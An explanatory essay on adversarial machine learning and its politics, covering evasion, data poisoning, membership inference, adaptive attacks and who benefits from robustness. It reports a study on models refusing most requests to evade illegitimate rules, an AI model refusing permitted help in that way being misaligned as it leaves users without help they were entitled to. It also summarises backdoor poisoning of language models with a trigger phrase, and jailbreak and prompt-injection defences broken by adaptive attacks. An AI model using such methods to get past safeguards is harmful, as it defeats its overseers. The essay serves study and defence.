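# The Social Effects of Adversarial Machine Learning Research and the Use of Its Methods Against AI Systems

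## How machine-learning systems are attacked

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and of defences against them. It began with spam filters and now also covers face recognition, malware detection, image generators and chatbots. In this field, an "attacker" is anyone who makes a system behave against its operator's wishes or extracts information that the operator means to keep. The term includes both a fraudster and a protester who does not want a camera to recognise them. Robustness is a system's ability to keep working as its operator intends when someone tries to disturb it.

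An ordinary program follows rules that a programmer wrote, while a machine-learning model depends on adjustable numbers, called parameters, that a training procedure sets from examples. To make a spam filter, engineers gather messages that people have marked as spam or legitimate, run them through the model, measure the error (the "loss") and adjust every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. They repeat this many times, then keep the parameters fixed and use the model on new messages. Chatbots and image generators are also trained and then used, but they produce text or pictures instead of labels.

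This procedure teaches the model whatever lowers the loss, which may not be what the engineers intended. That leaves openings for attack both in training and in use. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy for the US standards agency NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) sort attacks by the stage at which they happen and by what the attacker wants, controls and knows. The four kinds that matter here are evasion, poisoning, membership inference, and the extraction or inversion of a model.

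### Evasion

Evasion means altering an input so that a trained model produces a wrong output. The attacker must control the input and be able to find out which alterations work, but does not touch the training data or the model. The usual tool is a perturbation, a small change to an image, text or sound that is computed to alter the model's output. It is easiest to see why small changes are enough in a linear classifier, the simplest kind.

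Suppose such a classifier decides whether a photograph shows a certain person. The photograph has 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. The classifier multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight and adds up the results. It answers yes if the total is above zero and no if it is below. Each weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and the photograph scores +1. The attacker darkens each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.02 and brightens each pixel that has a negative weight by 0.02. Each change lowers the score by only 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, but all 10,000 together lower it by 2, from +1 to −1, so the classifier answers no. A change of 0.02 is about five of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image, too small to notice in any single pixel.

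If each pixel went up or down by 0.02 at random, most of the effects would cancel, and the score would typically move by about 0.02, a hundredth as far as under an attack of the same strength. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows that with *n* pixels, weights of average size *m* and a change of *ε* per pixel, the score can move by *ε* × *m* × *n*. The effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even when the change per pixel stays the same.

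Deep networks, which stack many layers of such sums, behave similarly because their designers build them largely from near-linear parts, which are easier to train. The attacker replaces the weights with the gradient, which lists how much a slight change to each pixel would change the network's output. Goodfellow and colleagues used this method to change an image by 0.007 per pixel and got GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, to misidentify it. Researchers still dispute whether near-linearity is the whole explanation. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) lists it among the most widely accepted explanations but notes that linear classifiers are not always vulnerable. A rival explanation is that models rely on patterns that predict the right label but that people cannot see.

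Attackers outside the laboratory usually use cruder methods than researchers do. Vassilev and colleagues recount that ID.me, a face-recognition service that US state agencies used to check benefit claims, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool it with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people in the second half of 2020. In another case, researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 that attackers had altered to get past it. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without computing which changes would fool the detector.

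### Poisoning

Poisoning means altering training data so that the model trained on it behaves differently. The attacker must control some of the examples, and developers make this easier by collecting much of their data from the public web. Cloaks, which are perturbations that people add to their own pictures before publishing them, also rely on this practice. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that kept learning from its conversations on Twitter, and users corrupted it in less than 24 hours.

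An attacker may need to plant about the same number of documents to poison a large language model as a small one. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The researchers added documents to the training text in which a particular phrase preceded gibberish. They were trying to create a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until the attacker supplies a trigger, which means the attacker also needs some control over the model's later input. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, which made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text. Researchers had previously measured the amount needed as a percentage of the training data. This suggested that very large models were fairly safe, because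 0.1 per cent of a huge data set is more text than most people could plant.

The attack's success depended much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data. But the backdoor only made the model produce gibberish on cue, a fairly harmless behaviour that Souly and colleagues chose because they could measure it during training. In a related experiment, further training on clean text also slowly weakened the backdoor.

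### Membership inference, extraction and inversion

The remaining attacks alter nothing. Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given item was in a model's training data. The attacker must have the item and be able to submit inputs to the model and see its answers, preferably with the model's confidence in them. The test works because training lowers the model's loss on its training examples, so the model tends to fit them better than comparable material it was not trained on. In the simplest version, the attacker declares an item a member if the model's loss on it falls below a threshold. A more careful attacker trains comparison models with and without the item and checks which group the target model resembles. Membership alone can be sensitive. If the training data came from a study of patients with a rare disease, a positive result indicates that the person whose record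 was tested has the disease.

In an extraction attack, the attacker tries to copy the model. This also requires only query access, though usually many queries, and the attacker uses the answers to work out the model's parameters or to train an imitation. Exact recovery is impossible in general, according to Vassilev and colleagues, so attackers settle for a copy that performs about as well. Extraction is often a preparation for evasion, because perturbations that fool one model frequently fool another, and an attacker can use the copy to find them. Inversion attacks use the model to recover information about its training data, for instance by reconstructing a typical face for one of the people a facial-recognition model can identify.

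### Threat models and adaptive attacks

Whether a system is secure depends on the assumptions made about the attacker. A threat model states these assumptions: who the attacker is, what they know and can do, and what they are trying to achieve. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without it nobody could show that the defender's claim is false. A typical threat model for images lets the attacker change every pixel by up to 8/255 of the brightness range and counts any wrong label as a success. In a "white-box" attack, the attacker knows everything about the model. In a "black-box" attack, they can at most submit queries, and "grey-box" attacks fall in between. Figures from different threat models are not comparable. For example, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other embodied systems,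 points out that the success rate of a planted backdoor and the damage done by a sticker on an object measure different risks.

Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. Cryptographers have followed this rule since the nineteenth century, relying on secret keys rather than secret methods. The assumption leads to adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence they target. An evaluation without them reveals little about robustness, which depends on the worst case, because ordinary testing samples average behaviour. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion inputs, a million random trials have a chance of under 0.1 per cent of finding the failure, but an adversary does not choose inputs at random.

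Researchers learned from their mistakes that a detector can withstand one attack and still be vulnerable to another. In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and attacked it as aggressively as they could. Only 0.025 per cent of the files evaded it, and they thought its nonlinear mathematics protected it. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) explains that the attack was suited to linear classifiers. Biggio and others then wrote an attack that followed the gradient of nonlinear models, and Šrndić and Laskov used it to show that such PDF detectors were vulnerable.

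The pattern persists more than a decade later. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-examined twelve defences for language models. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards, and others to stop prompt injections, which are instructions that a third party hides in material the model reads. For most of the defences, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero. Adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence, succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. Two defences that had let through as little as 1 per cent of a fixed set of attacks let through over 95 per cent of the adaptive ones.

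A privacy defence can also lose some of its effect when the attacker knows about it. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) examines a leak in the vocabulary of text fragments that a language model uses, and a defence that deletes the revealing fragments. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is certainty, the defence reduced an unprepared attacker's score to 0.548, but an attacker who knew of the deletion scored 0.694.

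Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* that treating the all-knowing attacker as the standard has made defences almost impossible to publish, while implausible attacks still get published. Their example is an attack on a model that flags suspicious look-ups of patient records, in which the attacker is a doctor or nurse who knows the model's inner workings. A nurse would be unlikely to have that knowledge, and someone would probably notice the flood of test queries. Even the weaker variant of the attack assumes knowledge of 30 per cent of a week's log, about 24,700 look-ups, whereas a physician working all seven days sees about 140 patients. Real models are part of larger systems with passwords, logs and staff, and Eykholt and colleagues want defenders to get credit for these.

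They are right that an attack can break a model without disrupting the hospital that uses it. But the argument is useful to an operator who can watch the queries and respond. It is much less useful to a defender who has to release the protection once and cannot change it afterwards. For that defender, the adaptive attacker seems the right one to plan for.

### From spam filters to language models

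In 2004 researchers showed that a few well-chosen words could get a spam message past a linear filter while keeping it readable. Spammers were already misspelling suspicious words and adding innocent ones. As filters improved, spammers moved their text into images, then added visual noise once filters could read the images. By 2006 Barreno and others had asked more generally whether machine learning could be secure, and had divided attacks into those on a system's training and those on the trained system in use.

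Attacks on image classifiers made the subject famous. Biggio's group studied these classifiers from a security perspective, looking for ways to evade detectors. Szegedy and colleagues, who published at about the same time, wanted to know what deep networks had learned. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would alter a network's answer, and found that it was almost invisible, though they had expected to see a difference in the object or its background.

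Researchers then did a great deal of work on defences, with modest results. The best-tested method, adversarial training, adds perturbed examples with their correct labels to the training data, but it lowers accuracy on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny pictures in ten categories. The models label 82 to 94 per cent of clean images correctly, but only 27 to 64 per cent under attacks within the 8/255 limit. One of the robust models in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), tested on larger photographs with half that limit, drops from 79.1 per cent accuracy to 53.1 per cent under attack.

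Those results concern a problem that researchers chose for its simplicity. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, argue that language models have made such problems harder on both counts. Deciding whether an answer is "harmful" takes judgement, unlike checking whether a model has misclassified a photograph. Attackers who alter images must stay close to the original picture, but those who write prompts can write anything, and can also retrain the model if its parameters are public. It has even become unclear what counts as being in the training data, since a model may be able to describe the plot of Harry Potter after training on reviews and fan discussions but not the books.

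Attacks and defences are hard to evaluate. Researchers often use a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, but the judge makes mistakes, and an attack may fool both it and the target model. A defence that uses the same judge as its filter automatically gets a perfect score. Companies also change their models without notice, so researchers cannot repeat earlier experiments. The cleanest test of membership inference is to retrain the model without the item in question, which costs millions of dollars for a large model.

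Rando and colleagues also present the opposing view that the field has moved from toy problems to real ones and that newer models are harder to attack. They accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but they see hardly any improvement in the worst case, and they doubt that anyone can measure progress on problems that lack agreed definitions. They advise authors to state whether they are exposing a real danger, for which a vague notion of harm may be enough, or advancing the science, which requires a more precise one.

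One of their complaints soon became outdated. They wrote that people still found better attacks on language models than programs did, and later in 2025 the more than 500 contestants recruited by Nasr and colleagues succeeded in every scenario. However, *Claudini* (2026) reports that by March 2026 AI agents working without human help had devised white-box attack algorithms that beat more than 30 existing methods, and *Automated Membership Inference Attacks (AutoMIA)* (2026) reports similar gains for membership inference. This makes a serious adaptive test easier to run, but a person still has to decide what the test should measure and what counts as a success, because the agents improve an attack by raising a numerical score.

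## The argument that securing AI systems has political effects

When an operator makes a system harder to disturb, the people it watches or scores lose some of their ability to disturb it. Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, concluded that research on attacks and defences affects civil liberties, whatever the researchers intend. The four of them (Kendra Albert, Jonathon Penney, Bruce Schneier and Ram Shankar Siva Kumar) came from law, human-rights research and computer security, and they took face recognition as their case study. If a "subject" is a person on whom an operator uses a system, or whose data the system takes, the argument runs as follows:

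1. Organisations use machine-learning systems on subjects who had no say in the matter.
2. Attacks are among the few means that subjects have of resisting or examining such a system.
3. A defence cannot tell an attacker with a legitimate reason from a criminal, so it hinders both.
4. Academic researchers supply both the attacks and the defences.
5. Researchers therefore affect who holds power over whom when they choose what to secure.

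The argument is only that the decision to secure a system favours somebody, which leaves open whether securing a given system is wrong. In 2019 DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced a programme to make machine learning "safe and incapable of being deceived". Albert and colleagues asked from whom it would be safe and who would be deceiving it.

### Bridges and land records

The idea that technical choices can be political comes from Langdon Winner, who asked in 1980 whether artefacts have politics. His best-known example was the parkways between New York City and Long Island, whose bridges were too low for buses. This kept out people who depended on public transport, most of them poor and not white. Winner thought there was evidence that the builders had intended this. Others doubt it, and Albert and colleagues also cite a 1999 article by Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper that counts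 the story among the "urban legends" of their field. The argument about machine learning does not depend on the builders' motives, though, because a bridge that is too low for buses keeps bus passengers out even if the engineer did not intend it to.

Albert and colleagues took the idea of legibility from James C. Scott, and it helps to explain why institutions want these systems. Scott described how states replaced complicated local customs, such as those about names and land, with standard records that officials could read and monitor centrally. A crowd used to be illegible in this sense, because a police officer might know a few of the faces but nobody could list everyone present. Face recognition makes it possible to produce such a list cheaply. A person who evades the system becomes illegible again, and robustness allows its operator to keep people legible against their wishes.

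### The premises in hard cases

The first premise is easy to support for some systems, but it does not hold for all of them. Clearview AI built a face-search service from pictures on the public web without asking the people in them, and anyone who wanted to opt out had to send the company an image of a government identity document. *Surveillance Technologies and Constitutional Law* (2022), a review of American policing, lists face recognition among the tools that a typical city force uses every day, and notes that US law does not restrict these tools as it has long restricted wiretaps. In *AuraMask* (2026), Lagogiannis, Agnew and colleagues write that police regularly misuse face recognition to identify and arrest political opponents. However, people who unlock a phone with their face chose to do so, and several US cities have banned their police from using face recognition, which suggests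 that residents there had some say.

Albert and colleagues support the third premise with the case of a protester and a bank robber who both wear masks. A face-recognition model receives the same kind of image from each, because the image does not show the person's intentions. The operator has information that the model lacks. A bank knows that the masked person is standing in a bank, and a court could let the police run a method for recognising masked faces on footage of a robbery but not on footage of a march. Rules about use can therefore restore part of the distinction that the model cannot make, but only if someone other than the operator enforces them, since a government that wants to stop a protest may call the protesters criminals.

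Unlike a camera, a chatbot can often recognise a legitimate reason for evading a rule, and its refusal to help is a product of training. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested 18 model configurations on 1,290 model-written requests for help in evading rules set by authorities that ranged from governments to landlords. Most of the rules were ones that nobody need obey, for example because the authority was illegitimate or the rule absurd. The models refused 75.4 per cent of the requests to evade such rules, yet they engaged with the reason for breaking the rule in 57.5 per cent of cases. When a journalist under an authoritarian censor asked for help, one model gave it and another refused. Even when a chatbot recognises a legitimate reason, it has only the user's word for it, so a model that helped everyone with a story like the journalist's would also help some fraudsters.

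Suppose a woman wants to know whether a company trained its face-recognition model on her photograph. Membership inference could tell her, and Albert and colleagues suggest that the answer might help her to bring a court case. But a stalker with the same photograph would send the same query, so a defence against membership inference protects subjects from one another as well as favouring the operator over them. The company could instead answer only people who prove who they are, but they would then have to hand over an identity document, as they do for Clearview's opt-out. The test also covers only the pictures that the company used for training. The police may search a separate gallery for matches, and her picture could be in it even if the test comes back negative.

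The last case is a lender whose model may be using race or sex to decide who gets credit. Albert and colleagues argue that retrieving the model by an attack may be one of the only ways to find out. (They call this inversion, though copying a model is usually called extraction.) Whether an attack is needed depends on what the tester wants to know. Someone who submits pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's race can discover unequal treatment without access to the model's internals. To learn whether the model uses postcodes as a proxy for race, a tester would want the internals or a good copy. A lender that limits queries to prevent copying blocks auditors as well as competitors and fraudsters who want to learn which answers win a loan. A regulator with the power to inspect the model would not need to copy it, so the second premise is strongest where no such regulator exists.

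On the fourth premise, academics do supply a good deal. Kalluri, Agnew and others examined more than 19,000 computer-vision papers and more than 23,000 patents. In a random sample, 90 per cent of the papers and 86 per cent of the patents extracted data about people (Nature Asia, 2025). These figures describe computer vision as a whole, of which adversarial research is a small part. Defences also come from outside universities. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, points out that companies have little reason to publish the protections they use, so the academic literature probably understates them.

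### The arms race

Albert and colleagues also describe a hypothetical escalation between attack and defence. A state uses face recognition to suppress a peaceful protest, and the protesters put on masks. The state adopts published methods for recognising partly covered faces, so the protesters switch to clothing with adversarial patterns. The state then hardens its system with a robustness toolkit from the Chinese company Baidu, and the protesters turn to 3D-printed glasses that fool the recogniser. Finally, the state stops using faces and identifies people by their irises or gait. The glasses come from a real 2016 paper, "Accessorize to a Crime", whose title implies that the wearer is the criminal.

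They concede that protesters in adversarial glasses may sound far-fetched. The first round has largely come true, since Lagogiannis and colleagues note that face recognition now works on people in masks. The later rounds look less promising for the protesters. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) examines a similar idea, a hat with a printed patch meant to prevent recognition. The patch worked much less well on models other than the one its designers had targeted, and anyone who sees such a conspicuous sticker can tell that the wearer is hiding something.

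Albert and colleagues present the scenario as a warning about securing systems, but its two harms have different causes. The protesters lose their anonymity because of defences, since masks would still work if nobody had developed methods for recognising covered faces. Surveillance becomes more invasive because of evasion, since the state turns to irises and gait when it can no longer make face recognition robust enough. If the recogniser had been perfectly robust, it would have identified everyone from the start and the state would have had no reason to change methods.

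So the scenario counts against both, though the case against evasion is weaker because it assumes that the state would otherwise have left gait recognition alone. A government with the money and the motive to suppress protest might well have bought it anyway. The race is also harder on protesters, since the state can upgrade all its cameras at once while each protester has to find new glasses. Lagogiannis and colleagues answer that delay has some value, because a system that needs an analyst's attention for each face cannot search millions of faces automatically.

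### Resistance from outside the system

Evading cameras is one of a wider set of tactics. In *POTs*, Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018) proposed "protective optimization technologies" that let people affected by a system counter its harms from outside, without the operator's cooperation. The tools aim to remove or at least reduce a harm. Failing that, they may shift it away from the people affected or expose what the operator is doing. Some of these tools need no mathematics. *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions* (2018), which makes the same proposal, describes residents whose streets filled with cars because the navigation app Waze was sending drivers through them. The residents reported road closures and heavy traffic on their own streets so that the app would send drivers elsewhere.

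Kulynych and colleagues wanted to account for harms like those in the Waze case, where the system was working as intended. In their model, an operator designs a system to maximise its own benefit together with its estimate of the benefit to society. Even a well-meaning operator causes harm if the estimate leaves people out, such as residents who never use the app. The harm is the difference between the benefit society gets and the benefit it would have got if the operator had used the true figure. Under certain mathematical assumptions, the harm from small errors in the estimate grows roughly with the square of the error, so doubling the error causes about four times the harm. The model strengthens the first premise, since an operator is most likely to overlook the interests of people who have no say.

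The awkward part of the proposal is that it can shift harm to other people. The cars that leave one street drive down another, whose residents nobody consulted either. Kulynych and colleagues expect arms races to favour whoever has the most resources. The same may be true between neighbourhoods, if one has time to file reports and another does not.

Al-Maliki, Qayyum and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good*, define their subject by its purposes and results instead. It is the use of lessons from adversarial research to prevent or relieve problems that harm human life, or to make beneficial applications possible, while "not introducing new kinds of societal harm". This includes work by a system's own operators, and one of their examples is a company that plants a backdoor in its model so that it can later prove ownership. The condition about new harm is harder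 to satisfy than it looks. Diverting traffic to another street might satisfy it, because the harm is of an existing kind. Glasses that drove a state to adopt gait recognition might not, but their designers could hardly have known that in advance.

### Whether the methods are neutral

Al-Maliki and colleagues regard attacks as neutral tools whose effects depend on context and intent. There are good reasons for this view. The calculation that hides a protester's face can also hide a phishing page, and a researcher who publishes it cannot choose who will use it. Engineers can likewise apply training methods for robustness to a pedestrian detector or a police camera. On this view, responsibility lies with the people who deploy a method, because researchers could never publish anything if they had to answer for every possible use.

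The best reply is that attacks and defences are available to different people. Anybody who controls an input can attempt evasion, but only someone who controls the model or the system around it can defend it. A person watched by a police camera, for example, cannot install a defence on it. Raff and colleagues estimate that training a robust model can easily take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as training an ordinary one, which further favours large operators. Both sides can therefore use attack research, while the benefits of defence research go first to operators, whatever anyone intends. This supports Winner's point without relying on the disputed history.

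The remaining point of the objection is that it is hard to tell from a method's name whom it will help. More robust image classifiers could save pedestrians or expose protesters, depending on where engineers use them. The argument gives researchers a reason to ask about applications, but it does not show that defence research as a whole is harmful.

### When robustness protects subjects

Operators of AI systems and the people subject to them often share an interest in security. Passengers and pedestrians are safer if a sticker cannot make a car misread a stop sign, and patients are safer if nobody can alter a scan to change a diagnosis. Even face recognition can protect its subjects. When a service such as ID.me checks benefit claims, a robust system protects anyone a fraudster tries to impersonate.

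Zhang thinks that the field should reward defence research more, and mentions driving among the reasons for concern. Zhang counted 644 different attack papers and 518 defence papers in 16 review articles, and argues that attacks diagnose weaknesses while defences are what finally make systems secure. Zhang's count treats tools against face recognition as attacks because they use offensive methods, but Lagogiannis and colleagues call the recognition system the attacker and the person who evades it the defender. One of the 16 reviews covers such tools and contains 48 attack papers. If all 48 were counted as defences, the totals would be about 596 attack papers and 566 defence papers, and most of the apparent shortage of defences would disappear.

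Albert and colleagues can accept the examples of cars and hospitals, since their conclusion concerns the choice of what to secure. But robustness can also hurt subjects in a way they do not discuss, because robust models usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Raff and colleagues calculate when robustness is worth the lost accuracy. Let *A* be the accuracy of the ordinary model, *p* the share of inputs that are attacks, and *z* the accuracy lost by making the model robust. If every attack fools the ordinary model, none fools the robust one, and all errors are equally harmful, the two models do equally well when *z* = *A* × *p*. For example, if the ordinary model is 95 per cent accurate and 1 per cent of inputs are attacks, robustness is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points.

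Suppose making a model robust lowers its accuracy by five percentage points. In 10,000 decisions, the ordinary model makes 495 mistakes on legitimate inputs and 100 on attacks, for a total of 595. The robust model makes 1,000. The additional mistakes affect people who attacked nothing, such as honest loan applicants or passers-by whom a camera misidentifies as suspects.

Defending a system against attacks is easier to justify if a successful attack does far more damage than an ordinary error, as it may in a car. The case for defending medical image classifiers is weaker than it seems because, as Raff and colleagues point out, anyone who could secretly alter a patient's scan could more easily alter the patient's record, and a robust classifier would not prevent that.

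### Whether real attackers use academic methods

Perhaps none of this matters much outside laboratories. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no incident that stemmed from a computed perturbation. The study also describes phishing pages that attackers had altered by cropping and blurring images, and a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The teams in first and third place relied only on their knowledge of phishing and needed 320 and 608 queries.

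Apruzzese and colleagues explain this by saying that a real attacker uses whatever works with the least money and effort. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human effort.

Other evidence supports this. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of practitioners, concludes that attacks on machine learning are less common than other security incidents. Raff and colleagues reviewed eight supposedly real-world attacks and found that academics had often carried them out without malice, or that a criminal would have had an easier option. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) adds that outsiders cannot see the gradients of models that detect network intrusions, and that operators do not let them send test queries. *Beyond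 Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) still finds no large-scale use of attacks optimised against a particular model, but it reports growing numbers of attacks on AI agents, including prompt injections.

If criminals do not use gradient-based attacks, protesters and loan applicants are even less likely to, and a defence against those attacks takes little away from them. People have downloaded Fawkes, an academic program that cloaks photographs, nearly a million times, but Lagogiannis and colleagues say that few use such tools regularly. The objection does imply that research on computed perturbations has a smaller effect at present.

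This objection does not defeat the whole argument, because the second and third premises concern attacks of any kind. Anyone can wear a mask to evade face recognition, and published methods for recognising covered faces can remove that protection even from people who know nothing about machine learning. Defence research can therefore have political effects even if academic attacks have none. The evidence is also incomplete, since a protester whom a camera fails to recognise has no reason to report the failure to a database. Apruzzese and colleagues write of their own thesis, "We cannot prove it (yet)". And if attackers choose methods by how much money and effort they take, past attacks may be a poor guide to future ones, because AI agents can now devise attack algorithms without human help.

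### Law and politics as better remedies

Someone who accepts the argument so far may still think evasion is a poor remedy. A ban on police face recognition protects everyone in a city, including people who cannot get special glasses or do not know they need them, and a court can tell a protester from a robber. Evasion helps one person at a time and does not require the operator to change anything. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) distinguish between evading a system, which means working around the people in charge of it, and contesting it, which means making demands that call for an answer. British students who objected to an algorithm that set their A-level grades forced its withdrawal, which they could not have done by each trying to evade it.

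The two approaches can support each other. A membership inference test may provide evidence for a lawsuit. Lagogiannis and colleagues cite Ashley Gorski, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, who argues that counting the people who take evasive action helps show that surveillance does harm. Albert and colleagues address their recommendations to vendors and engineers, so they do not rely on evasion alone either.

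People may still need to evade AI systems even when they can challenge them legally and politically. Pi and colleagues analysed 43 disputes over AI systems and found that success was often partial or reversible. Operators denied responsibility, restricted challenges or made concessions to gain time. The study covered well-documented, high-impact cases, so it cannot show how often such challenges succeed in general. In one case, Clearview AI did not comply with fines under European data-protection law, and it had no establishment or assets in the European Union that regulators could reach. A government that uses face recognition to break up protests is even less likely to let a court stop it, and its subjects may have little to rely on except the system's weaknesses.

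## What researchers say their work is for

Researchers' intentions influence which problems they choose, though their work can also have political effects that nobody intended. In *Adversarial for Good?* (2021), Albert, Delano and colleagues looked for evidence of those intentions at a large conference. Two of the four, Kendra Albert and Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, had helped write *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* the year before, and the group shared its view that attacks can help people resist harmful systems. They asked why researchers at the centre of the field so rarely build attacks for that purpose, and concluded that the field's values hinder such work.

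### Two kinds of values

Philosophers of science distinguish epistemic values, such as accuracy, novelty and mathematical elegance, from moral, social and political ones, such as the wish that research should meet human needs. Epistemic values help a researcher judge an answer, but they often leave open which question to ask. Suppose one group trains a face recogniser that can cope with patterned glasses, and another designs glasses that defeat it. Both projects may be new and rigorous, so a student choosing between them will probably think about who needs the result. A student who assumes that recognisers ought to work may never think of designing the glasses.

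Epistemic values can steer a field, so Albert and colleagues are too quick to infer that if researchers neglect attacks "for good", the cause must be moral, social or political values. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) describes a loop in which researchers prize measured performance, which leads others to choose work in which they can show it. Anyone who invents a defence for image classifiers can test it on CIFAR-10 under the 8/255 limit and compare the result with many others, but no comparable score exists for how much an attack helps a protester. A researcher who cares only about clear results therefore has a reason to work on the defence, whatever their politics. If this is the main cause, new benchmarks might change the field more than a new attitude to attackers would.

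### Ninety-one papers from one conference

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, required authors to add a statement of their work's "broader impact", including good and bad consequences for society. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) notes that the statement did not count towards the page limit and that authors received little official guidance on how to write it. The conference did not reject papers for a poor statement alone, but reviewers had to check that authors had addressed the subject adequately, and could flag papers for ethical concerns. According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), the organisers sent 13 flagged papers with strong technical reviews to ethics advisers, then rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors rewrote the impact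 section or removed problematic data.

Albert and colleagues looked for adversarial papers by searching the titles of all 1,918 accepted papers for "adversar", "robust", "poison", "steal" and "attack". They left out titles containing "generative adversarial", which refers to a way of training models to produce images, and were left with 154 papers. They inspected each one and kept the 91 about interfering with how a model works, which covered evasion, poisoning, copying models, and defences against these. They excluded attacks on the privacy of training data, such as membership inference. Sixteen of the 91 were "spotlights", a distinction for papers with high review scores.

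The four researchers first read most of the spotlights and noted recurring assumptions. They turned two of these into codes, or labels that a reader assigns to a text. The first was "robustness as a final value", the assumption that machine-learning systems should resist attack. The second was that attackers are bad and defenders good. They dropped a third, that technology is neutral, because they could not judge it reliably from the statements. All four coded every spotlight independently, and two of them, chosen at random, coded each of the other 75 papers. They settled conflicts by discussion.

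Of the 91 papers, 88 had an impact statement. The other three said only that the work was theoretical or had no foreseeable effect on society. Of the 88 statements, 62 treated robustness as good in itself, 11 did not, and the coders could not tell for the other 15. In the same set, 38 statements treated attackers as bad and defenders as good, 8 rejected that view, and 42 gave no clear indication. Some authors called the users of attacks "malicious" or "malevolent", which implies bad motives in a way that the technical word "attacker" does not.

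Huanrui Yang and others, who developed a defence called DVERGE, were among the exceptions. They wrote that no technique for improving robustness works only in applications that do good, whatever one means by good.

The authors named no negative impact in 43 statements. In the other 45, they most often mentioned security (23 statements), typically the risk that somebody would misuse a published attack. They mentioned other harms to society in 13 and the environmental impact of computing in five. Only 36 statements included a specific example of how people might use the work, mostly in self-driving cars and health care, where the people who run a system and the people it is used on usually want the same thing. Authors who think of robustness in terms of these uses have little reason to ask whom it might hurt. In five statements, the authors discussed the ethics of the research itself, which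 can involve tests on people.

### What the statements can show

Albert and colleagues' evidence does not fully support the term "final value." In philosophy, something has final value if it is good for its own sake, and a person who wants robust cars because they crash less often values robustness as a means. Yet a typical statement that Albert and colleagues gave this label was that robustness is a prerequisite for "safety-critical" uses. It would be more accurate to say they found an assumption that robustness is good whatever the system is for. That assumption is still the one that matters for their argument, because anyone who makes it will not ask whether a particular system ought to be secure.

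It is also uncertain whether the researchers who wrote the 88 statements believed them. The statements were required and reviewers would read them, and admitting that a paper might help a police state was unlikely to improve its chances of acceptance. Albert and colleagues acknowledge this limit by making their conclusion conditional on the statements being accurate. Fifty-eight of the 88 statements mainly repeated the paper's conclusions or plans for future work, which suggests that many researchers gave the exercise little thought.

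This was probably not unique to adversarial research. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), which collected all 1,898 statements from the conference, describes an earlier thematic analysis of 300 of them by Nanayakkara and others. *Metaethical Perspectives* cites that analysis for the complaint that authors were often vague and avoided discussing negative consequences.

A paper's silence about harms is weak evidence that its researchers saw none. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) reports on 100 highly cited machine-learning papers from 2008–09 and 2018–19, before impact statements were required. Ninety-eight did not mention any possible negative impact, and 71 per cent did not mention a need in society either. By comparison, about half of the adversarial statements from 2020 discussed some negative impact. The two sets of papers differ in other ways, but the gap is so large that the requirement probably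 accounts for much of it. Researchers seem able to think of harms when asked, so a paper may mention none only because nobody asked about them.

The researchers who ran the study also coded the papers, and they already held a view about what the field was missing. Having two or four people read each paper guards against individual mistakes, but not against a view they all share. The researchers also do not report how often they disagreed before discussing the papers, which would have helped readers judge how clear the codes were.

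The selection may have made the field look more one-sided than it is. Albert and colleagues left out research on membership inference, in which the operator's model is itself a danger to the people in its training data. Their title search would also have missed a NeurIPS paper with a title like *Fawkes: Protecting Privacy against Unauthorized Deep Learning Models*, which presents a tool for cloaking photographs, because that title contains none of the five search terms.

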